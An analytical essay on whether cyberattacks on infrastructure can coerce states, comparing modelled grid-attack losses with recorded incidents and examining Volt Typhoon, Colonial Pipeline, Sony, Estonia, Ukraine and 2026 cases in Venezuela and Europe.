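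A cyberattack on the power grid considered by Lloyd's would cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to *Insurance Journal*. In that version, 100 generators are out of action and the losses build up over five years, according to NBC News' *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion*. Lloyd's considered the attack technologically possible but not necessarily likely. Lorenzetti (2015) reports in *Fortune* that Lloyd's set the likelihood at 1 in 200, as a benchmark for insurers.

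The most important assumption is that the hackers can physically damage dozens of generators at about the same time. Stuxnet's makers needed five years to do something similar at a single site.

In 2023 Lloyd's published a second scenario, again with Cambridge researchers, about an attack on a major payments system. In the scenario, the attack costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including about $1.1 trillion in the United States. The losses come from disruption to businesses that depend on the payments, since the attack causes no physical destruction.

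In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) finds both figures hard to believe. He used to run a database of insured catastrophe losses, and he reports that no cyber incident has cost more than $40 billion and that the last one of about that size was in 2004. All the major cyber catastrophes from 1998 to 2024 together cost about $326 billion, less than a tenth of the loss in the payments scenario. He also compares the Lloyd's blackout scenario with the 2003 power failure in the north-eastern United States and Canada, which was not a cyberattack. That failure cut off about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. The Lloyd's scenario affects nearly twice as many people but costs at least 24 times as much.

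This comparison leaves out how long the power is off. In 2003, most people had electricity again within a day or two, whereas damaged generators could keep some areas dark for weeks. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a later study by van der Merwe for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that doing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is around $140 per person per day, which fits the 2003 blackout fairly well. At the same rate, all 93 million people would have to go without power for more than two weeks to reach the lower Lloyd's figure.

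Van der Merwe's blackout, in which 100 million people lose power for a week, would be about four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut power to 230,000 people for up to six hours, or at most 1.4 million person-hours. Van der Merwe's blackout would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many.

The study considers whether attackers could cause such a blackout by physically damaging critical equipment, or by setting off a cascade of failures across the grid and then preventing power from being restored. Van der Merwe finds no single technical obstacle that rules out either method. The difficulty is organisational, because the attackers would have to combine many different skills to attack dozens or even hundreds of targets. An attack that did $10 billion of damage looks considerably easier.

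Set side by side, the observed and modelled losses look like this:

| Event | Observed or modelled | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian blackout, 2015 | Observed | 230,000 people, up to 6 hours | Perhaps $8 million, at $140 per person per day |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Observed | Companies in many countries | More than $10 billion |
| Costliest cyber incident on record | Observed | | No more than $40 billion |
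| Grid attack, GovAI | Modelled | 100 million people, about a week | $100 billion |
| Grid attack, Lloyd's | Modelled | 93 million people | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |
| Payments attack, Lloyd's | Modelled | World economy | $3.5 trillion |

Modelled losses from cyberattacks in general are between a few times and a hundred times as large as the worst on record. For attacks on power grids, they are at least ten thousand times as large. The Ukrainian figure in the table is probably too high, since an hour without power costs less in a poorer country.

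The record may understate what states could do. McDonnell (2026) notes in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but no major power has been at war with it in the age of computer networks. Van der Merwe thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack, and that fear of retaliation or escalation restrains them outside a war. Johansmeyer's figures therefore reflect states' restraint as well as the difficulty of such attacks, and are a better guide to peacetime than to a war over Taiwan.

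A blackout can cause panic out of proportion to the economic loss, as a coercer might hope, but it does not do so reliably. New York's 1977 blackout lasted 25 hours, and rioting and looting may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. A similar blackout in 1965 led to no unrest. Johansmeyer finds only 22 cases worldwide since 1970 in which a disaster led to civil unrest, although earlier researchers counted 176 and 225. The best predictor of unrest is a history of it before the disaster, which an attacker cannot easily create.

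A coercer also may not want to do as much damage as possible. In another scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a state wants to be able to black out a large part of the American grid at short notice in a future crisis. It aims to cause billions of dollars in losses and shake public confidence without making US retaliation certain. The attackers must therefore be able to limit the damage, which NotPetya's makers could not do.

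## Why cyber threats are hard to make believable

A government may accept that a cyberattack could black out a region and still not believe a rival's threat to launch one. It has to judge the chance that the attack would work now (s in the model above) and the chance that the rival would launch it (w).

Armies can raise s by showing their weapons. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) gives the example of a regime that puts a mobile ballistic missile on television. Foreign observers learn what the missile can do, and it works just as well after the broadcast. But a foothold in a power company's network may stop working once the company knows about it.

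### The secrecy problem

The difficulty arises in four steps:

1. Anyone can claim to be able to turn off a city's lights, so the target wants proof.
2. Convincing proof has to include something specific, such as the name of the company or the flaw that let the attacker in.
3. The defenders then know where to look. They can remove the intruder, repair the flaw or disconnect the system from the internet.
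4. The attacker can no longer do what it threatened, and the target has no reason to concede.

Neuman and Poznansky imagine a threat to attack the flood gates of a particular dam, whose owner could respond by taking the gates offline. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, also considers cyber weapons ill-suited to explicit threats, because their power is often unclear before anyone uses them and revealing them weakens them. Even Dubber and Lazar accept that revealing them weakens them. They write that a ban on autonomous cyber agents would be hard to verify because disclosure "neutralises the value of discovered exploits" (techniques for taking advantage of flaws), but they do not consider that this also makes exploits hard to use as threats.

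How much this matters depends on how good the defenders are. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a target believes there is a 20% chance that a rival has working access to its grid, and the rival then proves it. If the defenders have a 90% chance of removing the intruder in time, the proof lowers s from 20% to 10% and weakens the threat. If they have only a 50% chance, s rises to 50%. Proof therefore helps a coercer whose target is sceptical and slow to repair its systems. A short deadline also helps, but a government may need weeks to agree on any important concession.

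Keeping quiet does not preserve access indefinitely. Companies change passwords, update software and replace old equipment, often without knowing that they are locking anybody out. According to the joint advisory on Volt Typhoon, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American partners issued in 2024, the hackers returned to the same organisations over several years. They probably copied one victim's password data from three servers over four years, and they took another victim's twice in nine months. The American agencies think the group was making sure its stolen logins still worked. A state that neglects such checks may go on making a threat it can no longer carry out, and its target may suspect this.

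### Authorship and resolve

The target may also not know who is threatening it. Hackers can route an attack through other people's computers, and a victim who traces the right machine may still not learn who was using it or on whose orders. Borghard and Lonergan argue that coercion in cyberspace works only if the target can tell who is coercing it.

Blagden thinks this worry is exaggerated. A coercer has to reveal what it wants, and the victim can retaliate against that interest without knowing exactly who holds it. If an unidentified NATO country attacked Russia, for example, Moscow could strike at something that all NATO members value. Blagden admits that this could punish innocent states and cause a dangerous escalation. But a coercer who hopes to stay anonymous has to keep its demand vague, because a precise one would reveal who made it, and a vague demand leaves the target unsure how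 to comply. An anonymous coercer also has trouble assuring the target that compliance will end the attacks, since no identifiable party has promised to stop.

Knowing who made a threat does not settle whether they would carry it out. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, discusses a *New York Times* story about American access to Russian networks, which looked like an attempt to send Moscow a signal. The article accepts that Washington has the capability, but raises the question of what Russia would have to do before the United States shut down the power in a nuclear-armed country. Moscow might take the blackout as the start of a pre-emptive strike. Such access makes it more believable that the United States could cause a blackout, but does little to show that it would.

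This problem gets worse as the threatened attack becomes more harmful. Blagden points out that a severe attack makes the victim more determined to punish someone and leaves fewer suspects capable of it. The political scientist Erik Gartzke, writing on the website Lawfare, compares a large cyberattack with Pearl Harbor, which badly damaged the American fleet but did not make the United States negotiate. A country can repair the effects of a cyberattack faster than the United States could replace battleships. Gartzke concludes that a "cyber Pearl Harbor" is pointless without an accompanying physical attack, because the target is bound to retaliate.

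Smaller attacks carry less risk but also send a weaker message. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Lost in Cyber Translation?* suggests that people may see digital damage as less serious than physical damage with the same effect. Its example is North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. Washington would probably have reacted very differently if North Korean commandos had broken into Sony's headquarters. This perception may keep cyber conflicts from escalating, but also makes it harder for a state to show that it is serious.

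### Signalling and shaping

Ben Buchanan, whose book Dubber and Lazar cite for the coercive value of cyberattacks, thinks hacking is the wrong tool for threats. In his terms, a state is signalling when it tries to influence a rival's choices, as NATO does when it holds exercises near Russia. It is shaping when it changes the situation directly, for example by stealing secrets or sabotaging a factory. In Kuo's interview with him, *The Hacker and the State* (2020), Buchanan considers hackers' tools excellent for shaping but "very bad for signaling", because they often need secrecy and other states find the operations hard to interpret.

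In a review of *The Hacker and the State*, Freedman quotes Buchanan as saying that signals sent by hacking "tend to lack calibration, credibility, and clarity". Calibration is the attacker's ability to do exactly as much harm as it intends. A lack of clarity leaves the target unsure what the attack was for, even if it knows who was responsible.

Dubber and Lazar claim that threatening infrastructure is a powerful form of coercion, and twice cite pages 129 to 207 of Buchanan's *The Hacker and the State* (2020) in support. Those pages appear to cover Part Two, which is about attacks and has a chapter called "Coercion". Although the citation looks relevant, the cases in that part mostly count against the claim.

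E-International Relations' review of *The Hacker and the State* describes several cyberattacks. Buchanan rates Stuxnet as more effective than Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. Stuxnet was secret sabotage, whereas the Iranian hackers wanted to be noticed, and they did heavy economic damage without changing Saudi policy. North Korea attacked Sony to stop the release of a film, but according to Freedman, the release was in doubt only once North Korea threatened physical violence. The two blackouts Russia caused in Ukraine did not change Ukraine's behavior either.

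Buchanan does find that states attempt this and that hackers were becoming more aggressive. This supports Dubber and Lazar's prediction that states will build weapons for attacking infrastructure, but not their description of those weapons as potent. Dubber and Lazar also cite the final pages of Buchanan's book for the claim that cyber capabilities give smaller powers disproportionate leverage. In his conclusion, Buchanan does warn that the harm hackers can do is growing faster than the means of preventing it. But leverage over another government depends on signalling, and weakness at signalling is one of the three main characteristics of hacking that Freedman finds in the book.

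### Giving away an exploit

Neuman and Poznansky proposed a way around the secrecy problem. A state with a stock of zero-days would privately send a rival's leaders its demand and tell them about one of the flaws. It might even direct them to malware it had already planted. The rival could then repair that flaw, but it would still have to worry about the others.

They expect this to work in several ways. The rival learns how sophisticated the state's other weapons are likely to be. The state shows that it cares about the dispute by giving up something that took time and skill to prepare, and giving up a more dangerous flaw shows that it cares more. Because nobody gets hurt and the message is private, the rival's leaders can also give in without public humiliation, which would weaken one of their main reasons for resisting a threat.

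Giving a rival one exploit as evidence of others is a clever idea, but it proves less than Neuman and Poznansky suggest. They think the rival can be reasonably sure that the remaining exploits are at least as damaging as the one it has seen, but a state with only one good zero-day could give it away and pretend to have ten. This bluff is attractive to a state that never expected to use the zero-day, and more so if AI makes such flaws easy to find. A software flaw is also only a way in. Russian hackers who were already inside Ukrainian power companies' networks needed months more to prepare the 2015 blackout, so a flaw alone would not have shown that they could cut off the power. Directing the rival to malware inside a control system would be much better proof.

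Nor does the sacrifice make retaliation any less frightening. A state can spend a valuable exploit and still be unwilling to start a war.

Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge other limits. Attackers often use the same flaw in several operations, so revealing it might ruin more of them than intended. The rival might misunderstand the message, and telling another country about a flaw can also be a friendly act. They think a state might concede something minor under this kind of threat, but the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout. In their later article on asking too much of cyber, Poznansky and Lonergan wrote that enthusiasts expect cyber capabilities, which are fragile and short-lived, to outperform conventional tools that often fail too.

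### Reputation and unspoken threats

A state that has already attacked one country can threaten another without revealing any access to the second country's systems. Risky Business' *Cyberwar via Cyberwar during War* (2017) interprets the Ukrainian blackouts this way. It argues that cutting power briefly made little sense under Russian military doctrine, and that Russia mainly wanted to show the West that it had what Western governments think of as real cyber weapons.

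If so, it succeeded to some extent, because Western officials and researchers have studied those blackouts ever since. They learned that Russia could cut the power for up to six hours in a neighbouring country it knew unusually well, but not whether it had access to an American or German grid. Russia's willingness to attack Ukraine, with which it was already in conflict, is also weak evidence that it would attack a nuclear-armed alliance. And the blackouts are a poor signal if their audience has to guess that Russia meant them as a demonstration.

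Unspoken threats have the same weakness. During the Galwan Valley border crisis between China and India, Chinese hackers reportedly broke into India's power grid. Some analysts think China meant to deter India from escalating, according to Good Authority, a political science website. An unspoken threat lets the coercer avoid blame and the target back down quietly. But the target may mistake it for spying or not notice it at all, and it has to work out what would satisfy the coercer.

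### Volt Typhoon as a standing threat

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into American infrastructure companies, is the best test of whether hidden access can work as a threat. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates its intrusions in Guam and on the American mainland to at least mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In the 2024 advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners reported signs that the hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years. In one confirmed case, the hackers had crossed into one control system and could have reached a second.

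Once inside, the hackers did little except explore the network and renew their access. The agencies took this as a sign that the hackers were not ordinary spies, who would have stolen information.

China denied responsibility for the intrusions into U.S. infrastructure. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that American officials were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame a criminal group, so the Chinese delegation's remarks in Geneva in December 2024 startled them. The delegation linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan, according to the *Wall Street Journal* account quoted in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025). Most of the Americans present, though apparently not all, took the remarks as "a tacit admission and a warning".

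The other interpretation is that China was preparing for war and meant to stay hidden. The hackers' behavior fits this better, because a government that wants to frighten a rival does not usually hide for five years and then blame criminals. The hackers deleted records of their activity and avoided leaving malware that might set off an alarm. Their targets also make military sense, since Guam has major American bases. Demarest (2024), in *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF’s Mahlock says*, notes that attacks on services such as water, food delivery and health care could hamper an American military response.

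The timing supports the same conclusion. The Chinese officials made their remarks about nineteen months after the Americans and their allies exposed the group, when China had much less secrecy left to lose. China most likely prepared for a war and then, after the discovery, used the preparations as a warning. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, treats China's hacking as serving both purposes, giving it leverage in peacetime and a way to "wreak havoc" in a conflict.

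The discovery of Volt Typhoon did not end the threat, which suggests that the secrecy problem is less severe than it sounds. The American government broke up a network of hijacked routers that the group had used to hide its activity, but it had another. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The new network relied on a rapidly changing set of hijacked devices, and *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used it to break into hundreds of infrastructure networks.

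American defenders can remove the group from any network where they find it, but they cannot be sure they have found it everywhere or that it will not return. Their position is like that of the defenders in the case above, who have only a 50% chance of success. The secrecy problem is much milder for a group that can keep breaking in than for one whose threat depends on a single foothold, where it is severe.

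Volt Typhoon may therefore have given China a believable capability. China's threat to use it is also more believable than most, because China would carry it out during a war over Taiwan, when it would already have accepted enormous risks. The implied demand, that the United States stay out, is fairly clear. But the attack would delay American forces most if it came early, perhaps before Washington had decided whether to fight. If American leaders expect an early attack, they will no longer see staying out as a way to avoid the damage, and the threat will do much less to deter them.

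So far the US government has responded by hunting for the hackers and publicising what it finds. According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, American officials regard the Volt Typhoon campaign as an unacceptable provocation, but see China's hacking of telephone companies as similar to their own spying. The threat could still work, because its purpose would be to deter the United States in a crisis that has not happened.

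### Why ransomware works

Criminals often coerce people with ransomware, locking their files and demanding money for the key. On 7 May 2021 a group called DarkSide did this to Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The attack affected the company's office computers, but the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Petrol stations across the south-east ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up. On 8 May Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million.

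DarkSide did not have to prove that it could do harm, because Colonial could see that its computers no longer worked. DarkSide also no longer needed to keep its method of access secret, because it had already locked the files, and finding out how it got in would not have unlocked them. A state can do the same by attacking first and making its demand afterwards, but this works only if the disruption lasts. After Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand within six hours, Russia could no longer have demanded anything in exchange for restoring it.

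DarkSide also offered Colonial a key to unlock its files in return for payment. When the company paid, it had reason to hope that the key would speed up its recovery, but the key was so slow that Colonial relied largely on its own backups. Service resumed on 12 May. A state could make a similar offer if it locked files instead of destroying them. Russia's NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their data. A state that wrecks a generator cannot undo the damage, although it can still offer not to attack other generators.

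DarkSide's demand was precise and small compared with the cost of a long shutdown (in the model's terms, V was much smaller than D), so even a modest chance that paying would help was enough to justify it. Colonial could also pay at once, and DarkSide could check that the money had arrived. A state could demand something equally modest, but it would take a large risk for a small gain. The concessions that might justify the risk, such as a change of policy on Taiwan, are the ones governments most resist, and a government can reverse them later.

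Most obviously, a state lacks the reputation that a ransomware group can build by keeping its promises. A ransomware group hopes to extort many victims, and they will stop paying if they hear that it takes the money and withholds the decryption key. DarkSide operated under its own name and even issued a statement that it wanted to make money, not to create problems for society. A state has few targets and seldom repeats the same demand. If it also denies its attacks, it cannot build a record of stopping when the victim complies.

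DarkSide got money from a company but won no concession from the American government, which entered the dispute because of the fuel shortage. Within about a week, the group said it had lost control of its servers and was closing down. In June the Justice Department said it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin the company had paid.

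## What cyber pressure on states has achieved so far

Governments have seldom changed a policy after a cyberattack, and researchers have found none that did so because of a cyberattack alone. The evidence comes from a count of several hundred operations between rival states and from a few better-known cases. No state has openly threatened to cut off another's electricity by cyberattack unless it gives in, so none of this evidence involves exactly the threat that Dubber and Lazar describe.

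### Counting concessions

The main statistical record is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which lists publicly known cyber operations between pairs of rival states since 2000. Valeriano and Maness (2018), two of the political scientists who built it, complain in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* that alarming claims about cyber threats tend to rest on few observations.

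Each entry is a whole operation, which may include thousands or millions of separate attacks. The researchers sort the operations into three types. Disruption is low-effort harassment, such as flooding a website with traffic so that nobody can use it. Espionage steals information. Degradation damages or destroys part of the target's networks, or stops them working. They also record how severe each operation was and whether the target made a concession. A concession counts only if outsiders can see it and it is roughly what the attacker wanted.

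Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Maness used an early version of the data in their 2018 book *Cyber Strategy* and found a concession in 5.7% of 192 operations. A later Cato Institute paper, covering 2000 to 2016, put the share at 4%. Version 2.0 of the data runs to 2020, and the team's announcement of it on the website of West Point's Modern War Institute gave a share of 2.8%.

| | Operations | Share with a concession | Number of concessions |
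|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber Strategy* | 192 | 5.7% | 11 |
| Cato Institute | 272 | 4% | 11 |
| Dataset, version 1.5 | 266 | 4.5% | 12 |
| Dataset, version 2.0 | 433 | 2.8% | 12 |

Only the Cato Institute's paper states the number of concessions. The other numbers in the last column are the share multiplied by the number of operations. By this calculation, the total has hardly changed: version 2.0 has 167 more operations than version 1.5 and apparently no more concessions. (The journal article on version 2.0, Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*, gives 429 operations rather than 433, which makes no real difference.) The percentage fell because the researchers added many operations that won no concessions, many of which were probably never meant to win any, so the fall does not show that hackers have become worse at coercion.

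The few successes also look different from the threat in Dubber and Lazar's argument. According to the Cato Institute's paper, most of the 11 concessions came from long American campaigns against foreign spies, usually Chinese or Russian. In every case the coercer was also using other tools, such as diplomacy, sanctions or military threats. Under President Obama, for example, the United States secretly retaliated against Chinese hacking while also negotiating with China. In 2015 the two governments agreed to limit hacking for commercial gain, but it is hard to say how much the retaliation contributed to that agreement.

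The dataset also contains no attack as bad as those in the worst-case forecasts. The researchers rate severity from one to ten, with ten meaning that the operation directly caused mass deaths. Version 2.0 has 115 operations at level four, a few at five or six, and none higher. The 2.8% figure is therefore decent evidence about harassment, spying and limited sabotage, but much weaker evidence about what a government would do when faced with a week without electricity.

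### What the percentage leaves out

The dataset may leave out threats that work. If one government privately threatens another's power grid and the second drops its plan in response, there is no attack to record, and both sides have reasons to keep silent. Successful deterrence is especially easy to miss because its only result is that something did not happen. If American leaders stay out of a war over Taiwan partly because of Volt Typhoon, they are unlikely to say so publicly.

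Failed threats can also stay secret if the target refuses and the coercer was bluffing. But a coercer who was not bluffing will attack, and the attack may become public. Researchers are therefore more likely to hear about failures than successes, so the true success rate of cyber threats may well be higher than the recorded rate, though nobody knows by how much.

The other large problem is that most of these operations were not attempts at coercion. Newsome (2018), in a review also titled *Cyber Strategy*, calls the book's 5.7% figure misleading for this reason. The book explains that states mostly hack for other purposes, such as stealing secrets, and spies who want to stay hidden don't demand concessions. Newsome compares the finding with the observation that most terrorism fails to make governments change course, which is true but not very informative.

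The published figures allow a rough correction. Espionage makes up 61% of the operations in version 2.0. Without it, about 170 operations remain, and even if all 12 concessions came from those, the success rate would be only 7%. Degradation makes up 10.7%, or about 46 operations. If every concession came from degradation, the rate would rise to 26%, close to the 24% that Pape cites for compellent threats in general. That is an upper limit, and it still gives hacking full credit for concessions that may have resulted from sanctions or diplomacy.

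A dispute between Russia and Turkey shows how hard it is to divide that credit. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian bomber in November 2015, floods of traffic hit Turkish state-owned banks and government websites. Turkey's president sent Moscow an expression of regret the following June. But Russia had also stopped package holidays to Turkey and banned many Turkish food imports, which surely did more than the cyberattacks to bring about that concession. The Cato Institute's paper treats the attacks on Turkish websites as a substitute for riskier military action. On that view, Russia used them to show anger without starting a war, and a concession would have been a bonus.

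### Estonia, 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many Russians and Russian-speaking Estonians saw the statue as a monument to the defeat of Nazi Germany, while many other Estonians associated it with Soviet occupation. Riots broke out in Tallinn, and for about three weeks floods of traffic disrupted government, newspaper and bank websites.

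Nobody attached a formal demand to the attacks. Estonians could guess what the attackers wanted because Moscow had objected loudly to moving the statue, but by then the government had already moved it. To comply, Estonia would have had to put the statue back in full view of its own voters, and the need for such a visible surrender makes compellence difficult.

The attacks were a nuisance. Customers could not always reach their online banks, which mattered in a country that did much of its business over the internet, but the attackers destroyed nothing and the websites worked again once the traffic stopped. Estonian ministers at first blamed the Kremlin but could not prove its involvement. An Estonian court later convicted one person, a local student.

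Estonia has kept the statue in the cemetery. In 2008 several NATO members set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, so if Russia was behind the attacks, its neighbour ended up better defended. Estonia is a poor test of coercion because it is uncertain who was responsible and what they wanted, but it is a fair example of how little an anonymous attack without a demand can achieve.

### Sony, 2014

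North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures had a clearer demand and came much closer to success. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un. On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled much of Sony's network, and over the next few weeks they published employees' personal data and executives' emails. They had first asked for money, and they didn't publicly demand that Sony withdraw the film until December.

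On 16 December the hackers threatened violence against cinemas that showed the film, and told people to remember 11 September 2001. American officials said they had no credible evidence of a plot, but the large cinema chains dropped the film, and Sony cancelled its release on 17 December.

The victory lasted less than a week. On 19 December the FBI named North Korea as the attacker, and President Obama said publicly that Sony had made a mistake. Sony then released the film online and in a few hundred independent cinemas. About two million people soon watched it online, and perhaps another million in cinemas. In January the United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea.

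Valeriano, Jensen and Maness count the Sony case as a failure because the studio's behavior changed but North Korea did not get the outcome it intended. Newsome finds this coding questionable. The distributors and then the studio gave in, the film never had a normal release, and other producers began to see films that might upset a government as riskier. That last effect is a form of deterrence, but a dataset of attacks cannot capture it because it doesn't include films that were never made.

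Some scholars who think that cyber coercion can work take Sony as their best case, and they explain it by financial cost and damage to the target's leaders. Sony had to repair its network, lost most of the film's expected revenue, and later agreed to pay up to $8 million to settle lawsuits over its employees' data. In the stolen emails, the studio's co-chair, Amy Pascal, and a producer joked about President Obama's taste in films. Employees panicked about their personal information, and Pascal lost her job in February 2015. As costs rise and leaders lose authority, these scholars argue, giving in starts to look better than holding out, even though the hackers have not physically destroyed anything.

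This account plausibly explains how leaks might put pressure on a company, but it explains less well why Sony cancelled the film. By 16 December the hackers had disabled Sony's network and published many of the worst emails, and Sony still planned to release the film. It cancelled the release only after the threat of violence. The hack presumably made that threat more frightening by showing that the people behind it were determined, but it was not evidence that they could bomb a cinema.

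A film studio is also much easier to coerce than a state. Sony only had to give up one comedy, so the demand was small relative to the harm, as it was for Colonial Pipeline. A government under similar pressure can use an intelligence service to find the attacker and an army to deter the next attack. The American government's intervention helped reverse Sony's decision. But governments also have embarrassing emails, and a leader with a weak hold on power might fear a leak more than a blackout.

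### The war in Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some analysts expected much of the coercion to come from hackers. War on the Rocks quotes a prediction that a destructive cyberattack "could pressure Kyiv into concessions and its friends abroad into meeting Russia's demands".

The weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were a good test of cyber pressure. In December 2021 Russia had published its demands, including a guarantee that NATO would not admit Ukraine, and it had massed more than 100,000 troops near the border. In mid-January hackers replaced the front pages of Ukrainian government websites with a warning to "be afraid and expect the worst", while a wiper destroyed data on some government computers. In February floods of traffic disrupted two large banks. Ukraine had little doubt about who was responsible or what they wanted, which are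 often unclear in cyberattacks, but neither Ukraine nor NATO gave way.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it used hacking mainly as brute force. On 24 February, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian hackers disabled modems on the American company Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. They made no demand. The attack also cut off tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept generating power.

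It is still unclear how much the loss of Viasat hurt Ukraine's army. A Ukrainian official at first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the military had relied mostly on other channels. The attack did not stop Ukrainian commanders from organising the defence of Kyiv.

Later that year Russia combined cyberattacks with missile strikes on the power grid. *Layered Ambiguity*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Sandworm, the group behind the earlier Ukrainian blackouts, timed a power cut to coincide with missile strikes and then released a wiper to do more damage. The missiles did far more harm. By mid-November 2022, Russian strikes had put almost half of Ukraine's energy system out of action, according to its prime minister. RUSI considers hacking less reliable than bombs for this purpose, but better for reconnaissance and for causing confusion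 in the first hours of a war.

Russia's missiles and drones repeatedly left millions of Ukrainians without power in winter, which is much closer to the Lloyd's scenario than anything hackers have done. Ukraine still did not accept Russia's terms. If destroying power stations over several winters did not coerce a government, hacking a grid that engineers can restart within hours seems unlikely to. But Ukraine was fighting for its survival as a state, so its refusal does not show that a government would also refuse a much smaller demand.

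Statistical research on the earlier war in eastern Ukraine, from 2014 to 2016, reached a similar conclusion. Two political scientists listed cyberattacks by hackers on both sides, such as the pro-Ukrainian Anonymous Ukraine and the pro-Russian CyberBerkut, and compared their dates with those of the fighting. If the hacking had put pressure on the other side's forces, the amount of violence should have changed afterwards, but they found little or no such effect. Hackers had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. Data from the Syrian civil war gave a similar result.

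Comparing dates has limits. Many of these attacks only defaced or overloaded websites, which nobody would expect to make an artillery unit withdraw. The comparison would also miss slower effects, such as a gradual loss of public morale. But it is useful because it covers hundreds of attacks rather than a few famous ones.

### The Caracas power cut, 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on Caracas. Parts of the city lost power. At a press conference, President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, credited Cyber Command and Space Command with helping to clear a path for the raid. A widely cited news report then claimed, based on anonymous sources, that a cyberattack had caused the blackout.

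The public evidence does not establish that a cyberattack caused the power outages in Caracas. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports that neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command has confirmed it, and that videos from the city show heavy physical damage at at least three substations, including large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil. Grid and military experts who watched the videos thought this damage was enough to explain the outages. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, has confirmed the location of the damaged substations.

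The length of the outages also fits a physical attack. A Venezuelan systems engineer whose team was in the country told CyberScoop that only limited areas lost power, for a couple of hours. She would have expected power to return within minutes if hackers had only opened circuit breakers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Ukrainian engineers also needed hours to restore power after a cyberattack in 2015, and a cyberattack in Venezuela may have preceded the gunfire. RUSI thinks the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks for spying, but leaves open whether it used that access to cut the power.

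Even if a cyberattack caused the blackout, it would not have been coercion. The raiders wanted to stop Venezuelan forces from seeing and coordinating, and they made no demand that Maduro could have met to prevent it. The United States had been trying to coerce him for months by building up its military and seizing oil tankers, and it used brute force when that did not remove him.

In December 2025, a cyberattack took down the website of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, and reportedly halted deliveries of oil cargoes. A week earlier, American forces had seized a tanker carrying nearly two million barrels. The cyberattack may have been part of the coercive campaign against Venezuela. PDVSA blamed the US government, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

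Three days after the raid, Trump announced that Venezuela would turn over up to 50 million barrels of oil, to be sold at the market price. PDVSA said negotiations were still under way. If the remaining government did agree under pressure, the power outages in a few districts probably had little to do with it, because American troops had just seized its president.

### The refrigeration attacks, 2026

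On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration systems at about 700 French grocery stores. The temperature in one supermarket near Bordeaux rose to around 50°C. The hackers also hit butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing cooperatives. French authorities reported extensive food losses and at least 15 fires, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). The same hackers moderately disrupted several small hydroelectric plants.

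A second wave followed on the night of 1 November. The security research team DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) lists victims in Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, Ireland, the Netherlands, Estonia and Portugal, and then in Romania, Germany, Finland and Italy. Hackers also tried to break into meat-processing businesses in Britain. In France, they altered cold-storage equipment at three sites of the national blood service, but a separate monitoring system caught the change in time to save the stored products.

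These attacks took very little skill. DomainTools calls the method "trivial", because the owners had left the systems open to the internet with their original passwords. This helps to explain why it is so hard to establish who was responsible. Three accounts compete:

- On 9 November, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, for the October attacks. Its evidence includes fragments of Persian text, along with software and servers that the hackers had used to explore other industrial equipment.
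- Two Russian-aligned groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, claimed responsibility in a video on 4 November. The Kremlin denied involvement, and Kitson (2026), in *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*, notes that the claims soon disappeared.
- Romania's national cybersecurity director thought the attacks unsophisticated and did not suspect a state.

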